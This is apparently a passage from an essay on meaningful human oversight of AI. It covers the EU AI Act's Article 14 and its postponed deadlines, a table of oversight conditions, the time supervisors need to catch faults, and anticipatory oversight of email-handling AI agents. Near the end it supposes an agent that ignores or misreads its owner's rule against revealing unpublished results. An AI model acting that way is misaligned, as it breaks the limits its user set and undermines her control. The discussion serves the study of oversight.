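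These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

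The three accounts largely agree on what an overseer needs:

| | Sterz and collaborators | Gaube and colleagues | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Causal power | Control or causal influence over the system | Ability to override its output and stop it |
| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Understanding of when to act | Understanding of its limits and output |
| Time | Implied by power and knowledge | Enough time and resources | Implied by effective oversight |
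| Personal state | Self-control and fitting intentions | Skills and motivation | Awareness of automation bias |
| Feeling in control | Not a condition | Not part of the definition | Not a requirement |

Time deserves more attention than it gets in the conditions and the law. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer, including comparing it with the sample solution. Many began by checking every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had the expertise to recognise a wrong grade but too little time to check every answer properly. A display of borderline cases might have helped them, but telling them more forcefully that they were in charge would not have.

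An organisation can check whether a stop button gives supervisors real control by comparing the time left once a fault becomes visible with the time people need to notice it, understand it and act. If supervisors have three seconds but need ten, they have no real control over that fault, even if the button works at other times. Similarly, people who approve an AI agent's actions without enough time to check them have no real control over those actions.

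AI agents make the shortage of time worse. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles dozens of emails and appointments an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every step, she loses most of the agent's benefit, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover harm too late. They propose that she exercise more of her control beforehand, by setting rules, values and limits and specifying when the agent must stop and ask her. She would later inspect its records and revise the rules.

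Under this arrangement, she might have considerable control over what the agent does while feeling little agency over any particular email. That need not be a problem. If she has told it never to reveal unpublished results and it reliably follows that rule, she has prevented such disclosures without having to watch for them. But if the agent ignores or misinterprets the rule, having written it could give her the false confidence that critics of useful illusions fear. She can tell whether the agent follows the rule only by checking what it sent.

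Baum and colleagues hold that someone who uses an agent to send email must answer for what it does, even when she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Elish's warning applies here too, since that opportunity has to be real. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this by separating failures to specify a rule, translate it into instructions, comply with it and inspect the results, because responsibility may lie in a different place for each. If the agent's maker gave her no way to see which emails it had sent, she would hardly be responsible for failing to inspect them.
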